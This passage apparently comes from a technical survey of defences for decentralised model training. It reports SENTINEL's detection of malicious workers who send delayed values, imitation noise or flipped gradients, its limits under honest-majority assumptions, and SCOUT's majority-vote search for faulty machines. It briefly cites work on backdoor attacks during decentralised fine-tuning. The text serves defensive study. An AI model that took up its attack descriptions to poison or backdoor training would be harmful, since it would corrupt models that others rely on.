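| Gradients | Values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients | Noise that imitates normal values | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
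| Gradients | Reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients | 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model but missed some weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of the missed attacks as limited, which fits their theorem that undetected workers can shift the result only in proportion to the detection threshold. The effect is still noticeable. A model with a loss of 3.82 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens, and one with a loss of 3.99 as if it were choosing among 54.

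Without the running averages, the verifier compared workers only with the average of the current step, and 77% of the workers it flagged for delayed activations were honest. The loss rose to 6.25. Dolatabadi and colleagues also designed an attacker that knew how SENTINEL works and tried to steer the signals gradually. SENTINEL caught every worker that attacked this way, but a single adaptive attack designed by the defenders is limited evidence.

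The imitation noise is inspired by Baruch and colleagues' small shifts, but it is random, whereas their malicious workers all pushed in the same direction. In SENTINEL's tests, false alarms increased significantly once more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked together.

SENTINEL had mixed results on larger models. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it detected 69% of the malicious workers under a mixture of activation attacks, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. With 1.2 billion parameters, it detected every worker that sent delayed activations, but 62.5% of the workers it flagged were honest.

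SENTINEL also needs an honest majority among the workers that hold the same layers. The experiments ensured this by fixing the number of malicious workers in each group. If an operator instead assigned 128 workers, 32 of them malicious, at random to 16 groups of eight, at least one group would lack an honest majority about 84% of the time. Larger groups would make this much less likely.

Workers in each group still average their updates to the layers they share, and a malicious worker can falsify these updates too. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest combining them with a robust aggregation rule instead. They tested SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan and found that training still worked, but the malicious workers in these tests falsified only the activations and gradients passed between layers. With three malicious workers out of eight, neither rule's guarantee would apply.

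SENTINEL is designed to stop attackers from disrupting training, and its evaluation does not cover backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack during fine-tuning by a worker that holds only a middle part of the model and sees neither the input text nor the output. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. It mentions a few test deployments but no active system known to pay its workers.

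### SCOUT: finding faulty machines

Faults are routine in large training runs even when one company owns all the machines. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, cites a study in which slow machines affected 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of the allocated processor time. The source of a fault can be hard to find. The machines wait for one another, so if one stops, the others stop too, and a healthy machine may be the first to report an error. If a machine produces a wrong number, averaging spreads it to every copy of the model.

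SCOUT looks for the machine that differs from its equivalent peers, meaning the machines that hold the same part of the model. For wrong numbers, it works as follows:

1. Between training steps, it gives all the peers the same input and the same random numbers.
2. Each peer repeats a small part of the training computation.
3. Each peer condenses its result into a 64-bit signature.
4. If more than half of the signatures match, SCOUT reports the machines whose signatures differ.

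All the peers do identical work, so healthy machines should produce exactly the same result. SCOUT therefore avoids the problem of non-identical data. It needs at least three peers, because a disagreement between two doesn't reveal which is wrong. To find slow machines, it compares each peer's time with the median. When training stops altogether, separate processes compare how far each machine got.

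Wang estimates that the repeated work adds 3/(20 × 50) = 0.3% to the computation if SCOUT tests one of 50 layers with three inputs every 20 steps. SCOUT also uses the test results to decide which saved model is safe to restart from, because the latest one may already contain wrong numbers.

Wang tested SCOUT on 16 processors by introducing faults through software. In one set of tests, it located the faulty machine in all 344 cases where a machine produced wrong numbers, including 64 with barely visible errors, and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. It also correctly diagnosed all 150 cases in which training stopped or a machine waited too long for data. These tests don't show how well SCOUT would find real hardware faults among thousands of processors. It can miss a fault that does not recur during a test, or one that affects most peers in the same way.

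None of the tests involved a deliberate attacker. Wang states that the majority vote is a way to locate rare faults and does not solve the Byzantine generals problem. A malicious worker could do the repeated computation correctly, report the right signature and still send false results during the training itself.
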